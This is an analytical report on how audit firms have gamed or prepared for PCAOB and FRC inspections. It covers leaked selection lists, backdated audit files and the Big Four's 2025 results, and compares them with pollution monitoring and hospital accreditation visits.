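| 2017 | 50% | Full list, but it reported the leak before changing the files |
| 2018 | 37% | None known |

The 2012 and 2013 rates match the SEC's order. The table's 2015 rate of 38 percent is also correct if it includes audits that other firms led. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with KPMG Audits* reports deficiencies in 20 of the 49 audits that KPMG led, or 41 percent. Inspectors also reviewed KPMG's part in three audits led by other firms, which makes the rate 20 out of 52.

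KPMG's published deficiency rate fell by 16 points in 2015, when the firm could do little with the leaked list except coach its partners. A KPMG spokesman welcomed the "positive progress", which may have been real. The rate rose in 2016, when the leak was most useful, so someone using these figures to work out when the leak helped most would probably pick the wrong year.

The 2016 figure is misleading because it presumably includes the replacement inspections. The PCAOB took until January 2019 to publish its report on that year, as Whitehouse (2019) reported at the time. During the delay, a former PCAOB member, Dan Goelzer, suggested that the Board might not have to publish one at all. The law requires a report on every inspection, but he thought the Board could perhaps argue that a compromised inspection was not a real one, according to Going Concern's *Where, Oh Where, Is KPMG’s 2016 Inspection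 Report?*

Even the original results might not have looked suspicious. In a sample of 50 audits, each audit accounts for two percentage points. When the underlying rate is near 45 percent, chance alone changes the result by ten points or more from one year to the next about a third of the time, so a drop of 8 points would not have stood out. The SEC's staff, who had just criticized KPMG's audits, would probably have taken it as a sign that the firm was listening.

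### The sudden improvement of 2025

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) improved far more than that in the 2025 inspections. Their combined deficiency rate fell from 20 percent to 8 percent, and EY's fell from 28 percent to 5 percent. Nobody has shown that any of the four gamed these inspections, but the results are a good test of how much an outsider can learn from published figures.

The drop is unlikely to be luck. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer who wrote the skeptical post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of a drop this large by chance at 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together and 1 in 6,000 for EY. He had an AI model do the calculations and checked them himself. The published counts support odds of roughly that size. The remaining explanations are better audits, a different sample, a more lenient regulator, or gaming.

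The firms say their audits got better. EY said its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, according to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). Firms can be expected to say this, but the PCAOB had also attributed the improvement in 2024 to changes including more in-person work, more training for junior staff and closer supervision, according to CFO Brew's *Audit quality improved in 2024* (2025).

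EY also dropped 84 audit clients between January 2023 and August 2024 to help improve its audits. If those clients were the hardest to audit, its deficiency rate would fall even if its remaining audits were no better than before. This is not gaming by the test used earlier, since EY could have done it without knowing which audits the inspectors would pick. It may be sensible for a firm that has taken on too much. But the companies EY dropped still need an auditor, so EY's deficiency rate could fall without auditing improving overall.

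The PCAOB did not noticeably change its mix of selection methods. In both 2024 and 2025 it chose 48 audits by risk and 12 at random at each of the Big Four. Its target team chose four more at each firm, except at Deloitte in 2024, where it chose three. The PCAOB may still have changed how it judged risk, which the public cannot see.

The table below adds up the counts in the KPMG report and in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP*, *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* and *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (all 2026).

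| Inspection year | Deficient audits among those chosen by risk | Deficient audits among random and target-team picks | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) | 59 of 230 (26%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 50 of 255 (20%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

These figures count against one form of gaming. If the firms had improved only the audits they predicted the PCAOB would consider risky, the random picks should have improved more slowly, but the random and target-team picks improved at least as quickly, in relative terms, as the audits picked for risk. Luck could explain the fall from five deficient audits to one, but almost certainly not the fall from twelve in 2023.

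A leaked list would be harder to rule out, because it would include the random picks too. But a leak is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The Big Four had 30 fewer deficient audits in 2025 than in 2024, while KPMG's review of seven bank files in 2016 probably avoided about four deficiencies. For leaks to explain the whole drop, several firms would have to have had advance knowledge at the same time and kept it secret.

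### Did the regulator become more lenient?

Kramer suspects the regulator more than the firms. He calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been about 17 percent if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14 percent without the 2022 data. He also finds the dates of the reports odd. All four had the same February date in 2025, but in 2026 the KPMG and Deloitte reports were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. One possible reason is that some firms objected to findings in their draft reports and persuaded the Board, or less probably the SEC, to remove them. The PCAOB's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they recused themselves from any decision about its report.

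Other evidence also suggests that the regulator has become more lenient. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB had finalized most of the 37 before its chair, Erica Williams, lost her post in July.

The timing favors a more benign reading. On September 25, 2025, acting chair George Botic told investors that preliminary results showed deficiency rates falling again (Ho, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, 2025). Six days later, EY forecast a rate below 10 percent (Bloomberg Law, *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results*, 2025). The new chair did not take office until February 2026. A rate below 10 percent meant at most six deficient audits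 out of 64, and EY ended up with three. If EY's forecast reflected what inspectors had found by then, the new Board could have removed only about three findings, a small part of the fall from 18 to three.

This does not clear the inspectors, who may have become more cautious after Williams left. But they remained strict elsewhere. They found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they inspected at BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms inspected every year. They also faulted 66 percent of the brokerage-firm audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). If inspectors were lenient, they were probably most lenient with the Big Four. Kramer fears this but has no direct evidence of it.

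An 8 percent rate is also less strange over a longer period. The Big Four's combined rate was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021, before it rose to 26 percent. Deloitte had 2 deficient audits out of 53 in 2020, a lower rate than in 2025. Kramer's trend line starts in 2022, near the peak, so it leaves out evidence that these firms had achieved low rates before. (Those earlier rates might themselves have depended partly on how strict the inspectors were.)

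Results from abroad are less encouraging. The international forum of audit regulators surveyed members from 52 jurisdictions in 2025 and found that problems had increased at the six largest audit networks, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The national firms in a network are separate businesses, so the American ones may really have improved while others did not. Still, the improvement seems to be specific to the United States, where the PCAOB has also changed.

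Better audits probably explain much of the drop, and EY's smaller client list may explain some of EY's drop. More lenient inspectors may also have contributed. Gaming has the least support of the four explanations, although the KPMG case shows that outsiders might see little of it.

### What evidence would settle it

Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would show whether the Board or the SEC removed any findings. The law keeps the drafts confidential, but Kramer points out that a firm may discuss its findings with its clients' audit committees. A committee could ask its auditor what changed between the draft and the final report, and why. He thinks Congress could probably get the same information.

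If the leniency began with the inspectors, the drafts would not reveal it. The PCAOB could instead ask experienced inspectors to regrade a mix of files from 2023 and 2025 without telling them the year or the original result. If the 2023 files passed more often than they did originally, inspectors had probably become more lenient. Restatements are a slower check that does not depend on the inspectors' judgment. If the audits really improved, fewer of the Big Four's clients should have to correct their accounts in the next few years. The drop in client numbers would complicate that comparison, and restatements are rare, so it may take several years to show anything.

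The most direct test for gaming is to repeat what the PCAOB did by accident at KPMG, by inspecting a second group of audits that the firm had no chance to prepare. A fairer version would choose both groups at random from the same pool and use inspectors who do not know which group a file belongs to. It would also need more than 17 audits. If 8 percent of the prepared audits and 20 percent of the others were deficient, the PCAOB would need well over 100 audits in each group to detect the difference reliably, but it inspected only 64 at each of these firms in 2025.

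## Rewriting audit files before inspectors read them

KPMG's staff revised the seven bank files in 2016 before the deadline for completing them had passed. Other auditors have rewritten files months or even years after the deadline. They did not need a leak, because the PCAOB gives firms notice of an inspection, which left them time to rewrite the files before the inspectors read them.

On April 21, 2016, the PCAOB's staff published an alert about the practice. *PCAOB warns against altering audit documentation* (Tysiac, 2016) reports that the staff had repeatedly found auditors deleting, adding or altering papers before an inspection without telling the inspectors. The staff warned that the penalty for hiding a deficiency this way could be far worse than the consequences of the deficiency itself. The alert came out less than four weeks after Wada's call to Holder, so KPMG's reviewers had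 either just finished with the bank files or were still working on them.

By early 2017 the Board had issued 33 disciplinary orders over failures to cooperate with inspections and 28 over failures to cooperate with investigations. Most involved altered documents, according to the PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight*. The orders barred 45 people and revoked the registration of 18 firms.

### What a team may change after signing

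In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1215* governs audit documentation. As in 2016, the team must finish its audit work, and the partner and other supervisors must finish their reviews, before the firm releases its report. Until the documentation deadline, the team can put papers in order or throw out duplicate drafts without explaining each change.

After the deadline, the team may not remove anything from the file until the firm's duty to keep it ends, normally after seven years. The team may still add papers, but each addition must show when it was added, who prepared it and why it was added. For example, a team that finds in June that it left a February inventory count out of the file can add the count sheet, but it must date the addition June, not February, and explain the omission.

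Sometimes a team discovers after the deadline that a test seems to be missing. It then has to find out whether anyone did the test and, if so, prove it with "persuasive other evidence". An auditor's spoken explanation can help clarify a written record but is not enough on its own. If the team can't prove that it did enough work, the firm has to follow a separate standard on audit work omitted before the report. So a firm may do audit work late, as long as it does not pretend that the work was on time.

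The standard also requires the team to keep information that contradicts its final conclusions, so an auditor cannot legitimately clean up a file by removing doubts.

### From 45 days to 14, and KPMG's two

In 2024, the PCAOB adopted amendments that cut the deadline from 45 days after the firm releases its report to 14 days. It reasoned that firms can assemble electronic files faster than paper ones, that a shorter window leaves less opportunity for improper changes, and that inspectors could start sooner (Federal Register, 2024).

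The 14-day deadline takes effect in two stages. For firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 public companies in 2024, it applies to fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2024. For all other firms, it starts a year later. KPMG therefore had 14 days to complete its files on most companies' 2025 accounts, while a small firm still had 45. Most small firms will first face the shorter deadline in early 2027, when they sign their opinions on 2026 accounts. A revised version of AS 1215 takes effect on December 15, 2026, but keeps the 14-day deadline.

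The table shows how useful Wada's March 28, 2016 list would have been under each deadline, again for a team that released its report on February 29.

| Deadline | File closes | Position on March 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 days (the standard in 2016) | April 14 | Open for another 17 days |
| 14 days (the new standard) | March 14 | Closed two weeks earlier |
| Two business days (KPMG's later policy) | March 2 | Closed almost four weeks earlier |

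KPMG adopted the two-day policy after the leak, when the standard still allowed 45 days. The SEC counted the policy among the firm's remedial measures when agreeing to settle. With only two days, a leaked list is of little use unless it arrives before the firm signs its opinion, as the 2017 lists did.

A lock also fails if staff can get around it. Humayoun Khan, an audit manager at PwC, had just helped archive an audit file when he learned that the PCAOB had selected that audit for inspection. The PCAOB accused him of altering a document already in the archive, according to Going Concern's *PCAOB Doesn’t Take Kindly to Auditors Who Alter Audit Documentation*.

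A deadline for completing the audit file makes misconduct easier to prove, even when auditors ignore it. Goldman & Co., a small firm, released an audit report on March 30, 2023 and had until May 14 to complete the file. On May 31 the PCAOB told the firm that it would inspect the audit. Between June 6 and June 22, staff changed 28 work papers and added four, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Three Accounting Firms Got in Trouble for Breaking PCAOB Rules*. The dates alone showed that the firm had missed its deadline. If the notice had come in early April, the firm could have made the same 32 changes and said it was still assembling the file, and the PCAOB would have needed emails or witnesses to prove misconduct.

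### Deloitte Brazil removes its doubts

The PCAOB's head of enforcement called Deloitte Brazil's conduct "some of the most serious misconduct the PCAOB has ever uncovered". It began with the firm's 2010 audit of the airline Gol.

The original audit file recorded two problems, according to the *Parecer do Comitê de Termo de Compromisso* (2019) from Brazil's securities regulator, the CVM. Gol could not match all of its aircraft maintenance deposits to particular aircraft, which could have required a correction of 52.6 million reais. Its booking system also did not properly record whether passengers had boarded, so its ticket revenue might be wrong. After Gol introduced a better system, it adjusted that revenue by 56.7 million reais. The file showed that the auditors had decided to give a clean opinion because they considered both problems immaterial.

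The PCAOB (2016) found that José Domingos do Prado, the partner in charge of the audit and head of the firm's audit practice, told junior staff to alter the audit papers before its 2012 inspection. The new version left out the auditors' judgment that the problems were immaterial and the reasoning behind it. An inspector could have challenged that judgment in the original papers, but the altered file gave no sign that the auditors had made it.

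Deloitte's internal investigation later found 56 altered papers from the annual audit and 14 from quarterly reviews, according to Going Concern's *Deloitte’s Brazil Firm Covered Up a Couple of Bad Audits*. Staff had also altered the file of a second client, which the CVM identified as Tele Norte Leste Participações.

The PCAOB noticed that some of the papers had electronic save dates from after the audits ended. When it began to investigate, several partners lied under oath. A senior manager from the Gol audit then told PCAOB staff that the firm's leaders were obstructing the investigation. He had recorded a conversation with the partner responsible for the firm's risk and reputation.

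The manager had altered papers himself, but the PCAOB gave him significant credit for his cooperation. It barred him for a year from leading or reviewing audits and barred Prado permanently from working for a registered firm, according to the PCAOB's *Attachment to Press Release* (2016). The PCAOB sanctioned 12 people in all.

Deloitte Brazil paid the PCAOB $8 million, a record at the time, and the CVM another 5.36 million reais. It also had to accept an independent monitor and stop taking on certain new audit work until the monitor confirmed that the firm had made enough progress.

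### KPMG in Britain makes papers during an inspection

KPMG's British firm, which is separate from the American one, twice misled inspectors from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which inspects audits in the United Kingdom. In 2015 the FRC inspected the firm's 2014 audit of Regenersis, an outsourcing company. In 2017 it inspected the firm's 2016 audit of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed a few months later.

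During the Carillion inspection, members of the audit team created meeting minutes and a spreadsheet about how they had selected contracts to test, and passed both off as papers from the time of the audit, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of barristers. A disciplinary tribunal found that the partner in charge, Peter Meehan, had acted dishonestly, though it found only a lack of integrity over the selection of contracts.

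The most junior person involved was Pratik Paw, who was 25. His superiors told him to copy the minutes into an old document, according to City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor ‘should have questioned’ manager’s instructions, tribunal says*. Presumably they wanted the minutes to look as old as the document. The tribunal thought the instruction "would have raised questions in anyone's mind" and found that Paw had become a party to the deception.

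The inspectors do not seem to have uncovered either deception themselves. The FRC opened its investigation in November 2018, after KPMG reported itself over Carillion. It added Regenersis in July 2019, again after a report from KPMG. By then the Regenersis deception had lasted about four years.

The tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million, reduced from £20 million partly because the firm had reported itself and cooperated, according to Jones (2022), in *KPMG escapes record fine over Carillion, Regenersis audit checks*. KPMG also had to pay for an outside review of how it handles inspections. The tribunal fined Meehan £250,000 and excluded him from his professional body for ten years. It fined three of his colleagues £30,000 to £45,000 each and excluded them for seven or eight years, and it severely reprimanded Paw, according to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis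 & Carillion audits*.

### A small firm that could guess the selection

At a very small firm, it may be obvious which audit file inspectors will choose. Heber Maughan, the partner in charge of every public-company audit at MaughanSullivan, learned in December 2019 that the PCAOB would inspect the firm. MaughanSullivan had issued only one opinion on a public company in the period under inspection, so he could be almost certain which file the inspectors would read.

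That file had been due by May 16, 2019. In late January 2020, Maughan created three new documents for it, according to the PCAOB's *In the Matter of Heber Maughan, CPA* (2025). Two were checklists on which auditors sign off each step of their work. His final sign-offs stated that the firm had adequately documented those parts of the audit, and he backdated them to February 2 and March 8, 2019.

In December 2022 he received notice of another inspection and began changing files the same day. He continued in March 2023, after the PCAOB had named four audits to inspect. He added tick marks and comments to schedules from his clients to describe tests the firm had supposedly performed. He also made lists of the dates in March, April and August 2022 when a second reviewer had supposedly approved each paper, but he created several of those papers in December 2022 or later.

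The PCAOB's enforcement staff were also looking into the firm. When they asked in 2022 for the final files of three earlier audits, Maughan created or changed most of the papers in one of them, more than two years after its deadline. In total, he gave the PCAOB altered files for eight audits. In February 2025 the PCAOB barred him and fined him $10,000. It would have fined him $75,000 if it had not considered his finances. Maughan settled without admitting or denying the findings.

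### The defense that the work was real

An auditor caught altering a file can argue that the audit work was real and only the paperwork was late. This must sometimes be true, since people forget to write things down and lose papers. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Brazilian Audit Firm for Audit Failures and Quality Control Violations* (2026) reports that the PCAOB sanctioned BDO's Brazilian firm in July 2026, partly because it had failed to archive more than 40 papers connected with its technology specialists' work. This was poor record-keeping rather than rewriting. Even KPMG, with its two-day lock, had problems retaining audit documentation in its 2025 inspection.

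But in several cases the defense was wrong. In 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned a former partner named Murphy, who had told inspectors that the papers for two selected audits were complete and just needed to be "compiled" in the firm's software. Many were incomplete, and days before she handed over the files, she gathered new evidence and performed new tests for one of the audits. Some of KPMG's reviews of bank files in 2016 also led to audit work that nobody had done before the firm signed.

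Carillion is a more awkward case because KPMG did complete the audit procedures in question, but in a range of areas it did so more than six weeks after signing its report (FRC, *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners*, 2023). An auditor could truthfully say that these procedures were "really done", but investors had spent those weeks relying on an opinion that lacked some of its support.

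Inspectors can't accept backdated papers even from auditors who did the work on time, because the file is almost the only evidence inspectors have. If a team adds a test to the file in June and dates it February, the record looks the same whether the team ran the test in February, ran it in June or never ran it, so inspectors who accepted such records from honest auditors would have to accept them from everyone.

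Hindsight is another problem. Suppose an auditor had doubts in February about whether a bank's borrowers would repay, but by June most of them had repaid. A memo the auditor writes in June will probably sound more confident than the auditor felt in February, even if the auditor tries to be honest.

If inspectors accepted late papers, they would also think the firm's other files were better than they are, because the firm would have completed only the ones selected for inspection.

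Regulators can punish a false record without deciding whether the auditor did the work it describes. The PCAOB did not decide whether Maughan had performed the tests he described. In the 2022 case against KPMG, the FRC did not allege misconduct in the audits themselves, according to *Big 4 firm fined £14m for Carillion audit failings*.

An auditor who did the work can still add a paper openly and support it with evidence from the time, such as an email to the client about the test. The auditor may be punished anyway. Another small firm, Heaton & Co., generally disclosed to inspectors that it had created and changed papers after the deadline, but the PCAOB sanctioned it for not completing its files on time and not adequately documenting the changes. An auditor with an incomplete file may therefore be tempted to hide the problem, although the penalties for hiding it are usually much worse.

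### Which traces gave auditors away, and which controls failed

Save dates exposed Deloitte Brazil, but auditors can tamper with those too. Staff at Raines & Fischer, a New York firm, altered papers before inspections in 2020 and 2022. They changed their computers' clocks and printed documents to PDF to hide the changes, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions firm for deceiving inspection staff*. Changing the clock makes a new file look old, and a PDF leaves out the original file's editing history. Maughan also converted his papers to PDF before giving them to inspectors in 2023.

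A large set of false dates is harder to keep consistent. Maughan's lists showed a reviewer approving papers months before he made them. The PCAOB did not explain in its order how it discovered this, but it must have had independent evidence of when the papers first existed. Without that evidence, the lists might have looked normal.

In several of the other cases, the information came from inside the firm. An insider helped expose the obstruction at Deloitte Brazil, and KPMG reported itself in both Britain and the United States. Fruci & Associates, a small firm, also reported itself after learning that some of the audit work had never been done, according to King & Spalding. Jennifer Crofoot, a partner there, had altered a file after the PCAOB selected it. The PCAOB (2025) found that Crofoot had issued clean opinions without the required approval of a second reviewer, and in some instances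 without any work on important accounts. It barred Crofoot and fined Fruci $50,000 for the weak controls that had let this happen.

These cases probably overstate how often insiders come forward, since altered files that nobody reports are less likely to become known.

The internal controls often depended on the people who were cheating or protecting the cheats. At Deloitte Brazil, the head of the audit practice ordered the changes, and the PCAOB found that the partners responsible for risk and professional standards had helped obstruct its investigation. The managing partner of Raines & Fischer, who was in charge of quality control, knew about the alterations before both inspections and did nothing. The PCAOB revoked the firm's registration and fined the firm $200,000. It also fined him and two other partners a total of $265,000.

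Deloitte Brazil altered papers that were already in its archive, so archiving had not protected them. Earlier versions probably survived somewhere, because the firm could later count the altered papers and regulators could describe their original contents. If someone outside the audit practice had held those versions and compared them with the papers the inspectors received, that person would probably have found the changes in 2012.

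## Predicting the selection and preparing for it within the rules

Deloitte Brazil and KPMG's British firm created false papers because they had already signed the audits that inspectors were going to read. A firm that guesses which audits will be selected while they are still under way can strengthen the files openly, without backdating anything. Guessing is also legal, unlike obtaining the list of selected audits.

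Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chair and a former senior partner at EY, described the practice to the Board's investor advisers in April 2026. He said that firms identify the riskier clients that inspectors might choose, and then "they send an army of people out there to review their workpapers" (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). He gave no figures and did not say whether these reviews usually happen before or after the firm signs its opinion, a difference that matters a great deal to investors. He apparently saw nothing wrong with the practice, since he mentioned it while arguing that firms already have good reasons to audit well.

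### How a firm can guess

Inspectors choose most audits by risk, and a firm can see most of the signs of risk they look for. A client's size, industry and market value are public. *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member*, published by NACD, an association of company directors, says inspectors also look for companies that stand out. Other signs are confidential, but the firm already has them. According to the Center for Audit Quality, they include the results of the firm's internal inspections and each partner's inspection history.

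The main thing the firm doesn't know is how much weight the PCAOB gives each factor. KPMG hired its consultant to help with this kind of prediction, and the SEC seems to have objected only to the stolen criteria that Sweet supplied.

Most American audit partners try to predict which of their audits the PCAOB will inspect, according to 2013 research cited in Bhaskar's *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* It is less clear how often they are right. Aobdia's *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality* uses confidential PCAOB data to show that partners can foresee both when their own firm will inspect them and which of their audits it will choose. The PCAOB's choices are probably harder to predict, since partners know their own firm's routines better and the PCAOB picks some audits at random.

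### Extra reviewers and coached answers

Once a firm has a list of likely targets, it can send in specialists from its national office. *Auditors' National Office Consultations*, a study of PCAOB inspection data, found that 73 percent of inspected audits involved a formal consultation with that office. Audits with more extensive consultations were less likely to receive a Part I finding, so the specialists' help seems to improve audits, or at least to satisfy inspectors. But firms may have consulted the office because the accounting was difficult, whether or not they expected an inspection.

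*The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, by Aobdia and Petacchi, examines how audit teams respond when they expect an internal inspection. Teams concentrated their effort on the audit that the firm later selected, which raised their chance of a good rating. The client's financial reporting also seemed to improve somewhat that year. After a good rating, effort fell back to its earlier level, while teams with a bad rating worked harder on that client in later years.

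In the earlier version of this research, the extra work improved clients' reporting only at firms whose internal inspections the PCAOB considered effective. At other firms, it probably went into excessive documentation. An outsider who sees only the hours or the rating therefore can't tell whether the extra work improved the audit or only added documentation.

Coaching starts later, when the firm knows which audit was selected and has usually finished it. KPMG trained its staff to give inspectors the "best first answer". The SEC described this training without treating it as misconduct, but KPMG did commit misconduct when it used stolen information to tell partners why the PCAOB had chosen their audits. A partner could lawfully prepare for many of the same questions by asking what makes the client look risky.

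Coaching doesn't help investors in the selected company, who have already relied on the audit opinion. It probably matters most when the evidence is in the file and the dispute is about judgment, as with a bank's loan-loss allowance.

### Whether this counts as gaming

The case for letting firms prepare is that inspections are supposed to make auditors work harder, especially on the audits most likely to be wrong, and work done before a firm signs its opinion makes that opinion more reliable for investors. A firm might well review its riskiest clients even if the PCAOB did not exist.

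Preparation makes the inspected sample better than the rest of the firm's work. Suppose 20 percent of a firm's 1,000 audits are deficient. The firm gives extra attention to the 100 it thinks inspectors are most likely to choose, which cuts the deficiency rate among them to 10 percent. The inspectors then pick 40 audits from those 100 and 20 from the rest. They should find about eight deficient audits, or 13 percent, but the rate across the whole firm is still 19 percent. An audit committee reading the report would think the firm's deficiency rate had fallen by about a third, although it had fallen by only a twentieth.

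It is hard to test whether a firm would have done the same without knowing the selection, because its riskiest clients are mostly the ones most likely to be inspected. The files that inspectors are unlikely to choose are more useful evidence. If those improve too, the firm has probably become a better auditor. If they stay the same, the published rate makes the firm's audits look better overall than they are, though some investors have still gained. If they get worse because their best people were moved to audits more likely to be inspected, the firm has improved its inspection results by weakening its audits of other clients.

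In 2013, Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, worried that partners might assign staff and hours based on how likely an audit was to be inspected. If so, she asked, "what's happening on the audits that partners think are not being inspected?"

### What happens to the other audits

There are a lot of these audits. Bhaskar estimates that the PCAOB inspected about 9 percent of American public companies' audits in 2018.

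Bhaskar tested Franzel's worry in a laboratory. Over 20 rounds, each participant played an auditor with two clients, one more likely than the other to have misstated its accounts. Effort was limited and cost money, but it gave a more reliable signal of whether the accounts were right. Some participants faced inspections, which were more likely to cover the riskier client and carried a penalty for too little effort. Bhaskar set the payoffs so that the most profitable choices were the same with and without inspections, so any change in behavior had to come from how people reacted to being inspected.

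Inspections increased effort only on the riskier client, and they worsened decisions about the safer one. Participants who faced inspections were more likely to give the safer client a clean report after receiving a signal that its accounts were very probably wrong. Bhaskar's explanation is that worry about the riskier client, the likely target of inspection, drew their attention away from the safer one.

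A laboratory game leaves out most of what happens in an audit firm, including review by colleagues. In a supplementary study where resources were less tight, Bhaskar found evidence suggesting that the harm is limited to auditors who are short of resources. That is not very reassuring, because many companies close their books in December, so their auditors are busy at the same time.

Research on real audits is more encouraging. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) describes a study that Aobdia did while working at the PCAOB. He had its inspection data for 2003 to 2013, including company names, and audit hours at the eight largest firms for 2008 to 2013. After a Part I finding, the hours spent on that client rose by 9 percent the next year compared with uninspected audits, and partners' hours rose by 20 percent. Two years later the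 clients had fewer restatements, so the firms were probably doing more than improving their paperwork.

Auditors also put more hours into uninspected audits if the same partner or office had received a finding on another audit. This is the best evidence that inspections improve work the inspectors never see. But because these auditors were responding to a recent finding against their own partner or office, we can't infer much about audits of safe-looking clients in offices with clean records.

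When an audit passed inspection, its quality fell the next year and its hours fell the year after that. In Aobdia's data, 72 percent of inspected audits passed. He offers two reasons for the declines. Passing makes another inspection of the same client less likely the next year, and it may also persuade a firm that it was doing more work than it needed to. More random selection would help only with the first. Auditors who specialized in the client's industry did not let up, perhaps because their clients expected better work.

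It would help to know how much of auditors' effort comes from fear of this year's inspection and how much from fear of closer scrutiny later. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the two separately but has no results yet.

The audits that the PCAOB picks at random are the most direct evidence on files that a firm had no special reason to prepare. At the Big Four, audits picked at random or by the target team improved at least as quickly between 2023 and 2025 as those chosen by risk. Lawful preparation probably makes the published rates look better than they should, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they fell.

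### Hiring former inspectors

A firm can also hire people who know how inspectors think. George Mason University (2024) reports that large firms began hiring significant numbers of PCAOB staff after a string of weak inspection reports in the early 2010s.

Bradley Hendricks, Wayne Landsman and F. Dimas Peña-Romera studied whether this was mostly legitimate. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, they used LinkedIn to find 104 people who had left inspection jobs at the PCAOB for senior posts at the 11 largest audit firms, and compared the hires with data from 2,361 inspections. Firms typically hired one former inspector in the 18 months after an inspection. A firm with about 16 deficiencies, rather than about 9, hired roughly two.

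The researchers reasoned that stolen information would help immediately and then become outdated, while training colleagues and changing procedures would take longer to help. Inspection results tended to improve the year after the hire rather than the same year, so the researchers concluded that firms were mostly gaining expertise. They also looked at hires from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules. Those hires knew accounting well but had no special knowledge of inspections, and inspection results did not improve after they arrived.

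The timing test is weaker than it sounds, because KPMG would have passed it. The firm hired Sweet and Holder in 2015, but the leak helped its inspection results most in 2016. Still, one firm's leak could hardly produce a pattern across 11 firms, and it is more plausible that most of the hires were honest than that most of the firms stole lists. Landsman's professorship is named after KPMG, though nothing suggests that this affected the study.

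A bigger problem is that the researchers measured improvement by inspection results, which would improve whether a former inspector taught auditors to test estimates properly or taught them which phrases satisfy inspectors. The comparison with the accounting-standards hires shows that knowledge of the PCAOB was valuable, but not which kind of knowledge mattered. A former inspector also can't easily separate general experience from confidential memories, and can remember which clients worried the inspectors last year without taking any files.

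### What air monitors and hospital visits show

In two other fields, researchers could measure what happens when nobody is inspecting. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties keep particulate pollution below a legal limit. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites take a sample only once every six days, and it publishes the next year's sampling dates in advance. This schedule cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring.

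Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particulate pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7 percent when a county had recently come close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. It disappeared when a monitor was retired, and sites with daily monitoring had no gap. It is hard to think of a natural cause that would follow the EPA's monitoring schedule so closely.

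Local governments may have helped make the air cleaner on monitored days. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to pollute less, on those days than on others. Each warning could do some good, as can an auditor's preparation of a risky file. But the monitors recorded cleaner air than people breathed on the five unmonitored days between readings.

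Keeping the date secret does not entirely solve the problem. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, visits them without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during these visits with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, using data from 2008 to 2012. In inspection weeks, 7.03 percent of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21 percent in the other weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points. At major teaching hospitals the rate fell further, from 6.41 to 5.93 percent.

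These are small differences, but many people go to hospital. If the 1.46 million patients admitted in the surrounding weeks had enjoyed the same advantage, about 1,750 fewer would have died. (The statistical uncertainty is wide, from about 150 to 3,200.)

The hospitals were not simply improving what the inspectors measured. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that infection rates, for instance, did not change, and that the researchers suspect staff were generally more alert. The benefit faded soon after the inspectors left, so although the good care during the visit was real, it was a poor guide to care in an ordinary week.

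An audit inspector has an advantage over a hospital inspector because the work is already finished when the inspection begins. If the firm has locked the file and could not predict the selection, the auditors can change only what they say about the work once the inspectors arrive. To prepare the file itself, the firm has to make a good guess, before locking it, about which audits the inspectors will select.

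### The PCAOB's 2026 redesign

The PCAOB now plans to rely more on the firms' own assessments of risk, which could make its selections easier to guess. Logothetis compares audit inspections to aviation safety, where he says the Federal Aviation Administration checks an airline's maintenance records and internal processes rather than picking 55 aircraft from its fleet to inspect. He wants inspectors to focus mainly on a firm's system of quality control and to use individual audits to see whether the system works in practice.

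The plan builds on QC 1000, a new standard that requires each firm to design quality controls around its own risks and report to the PCAOB every year on how well they work (CFO Brew, *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*). The Board eased some of the requirements in September 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes on November 2, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

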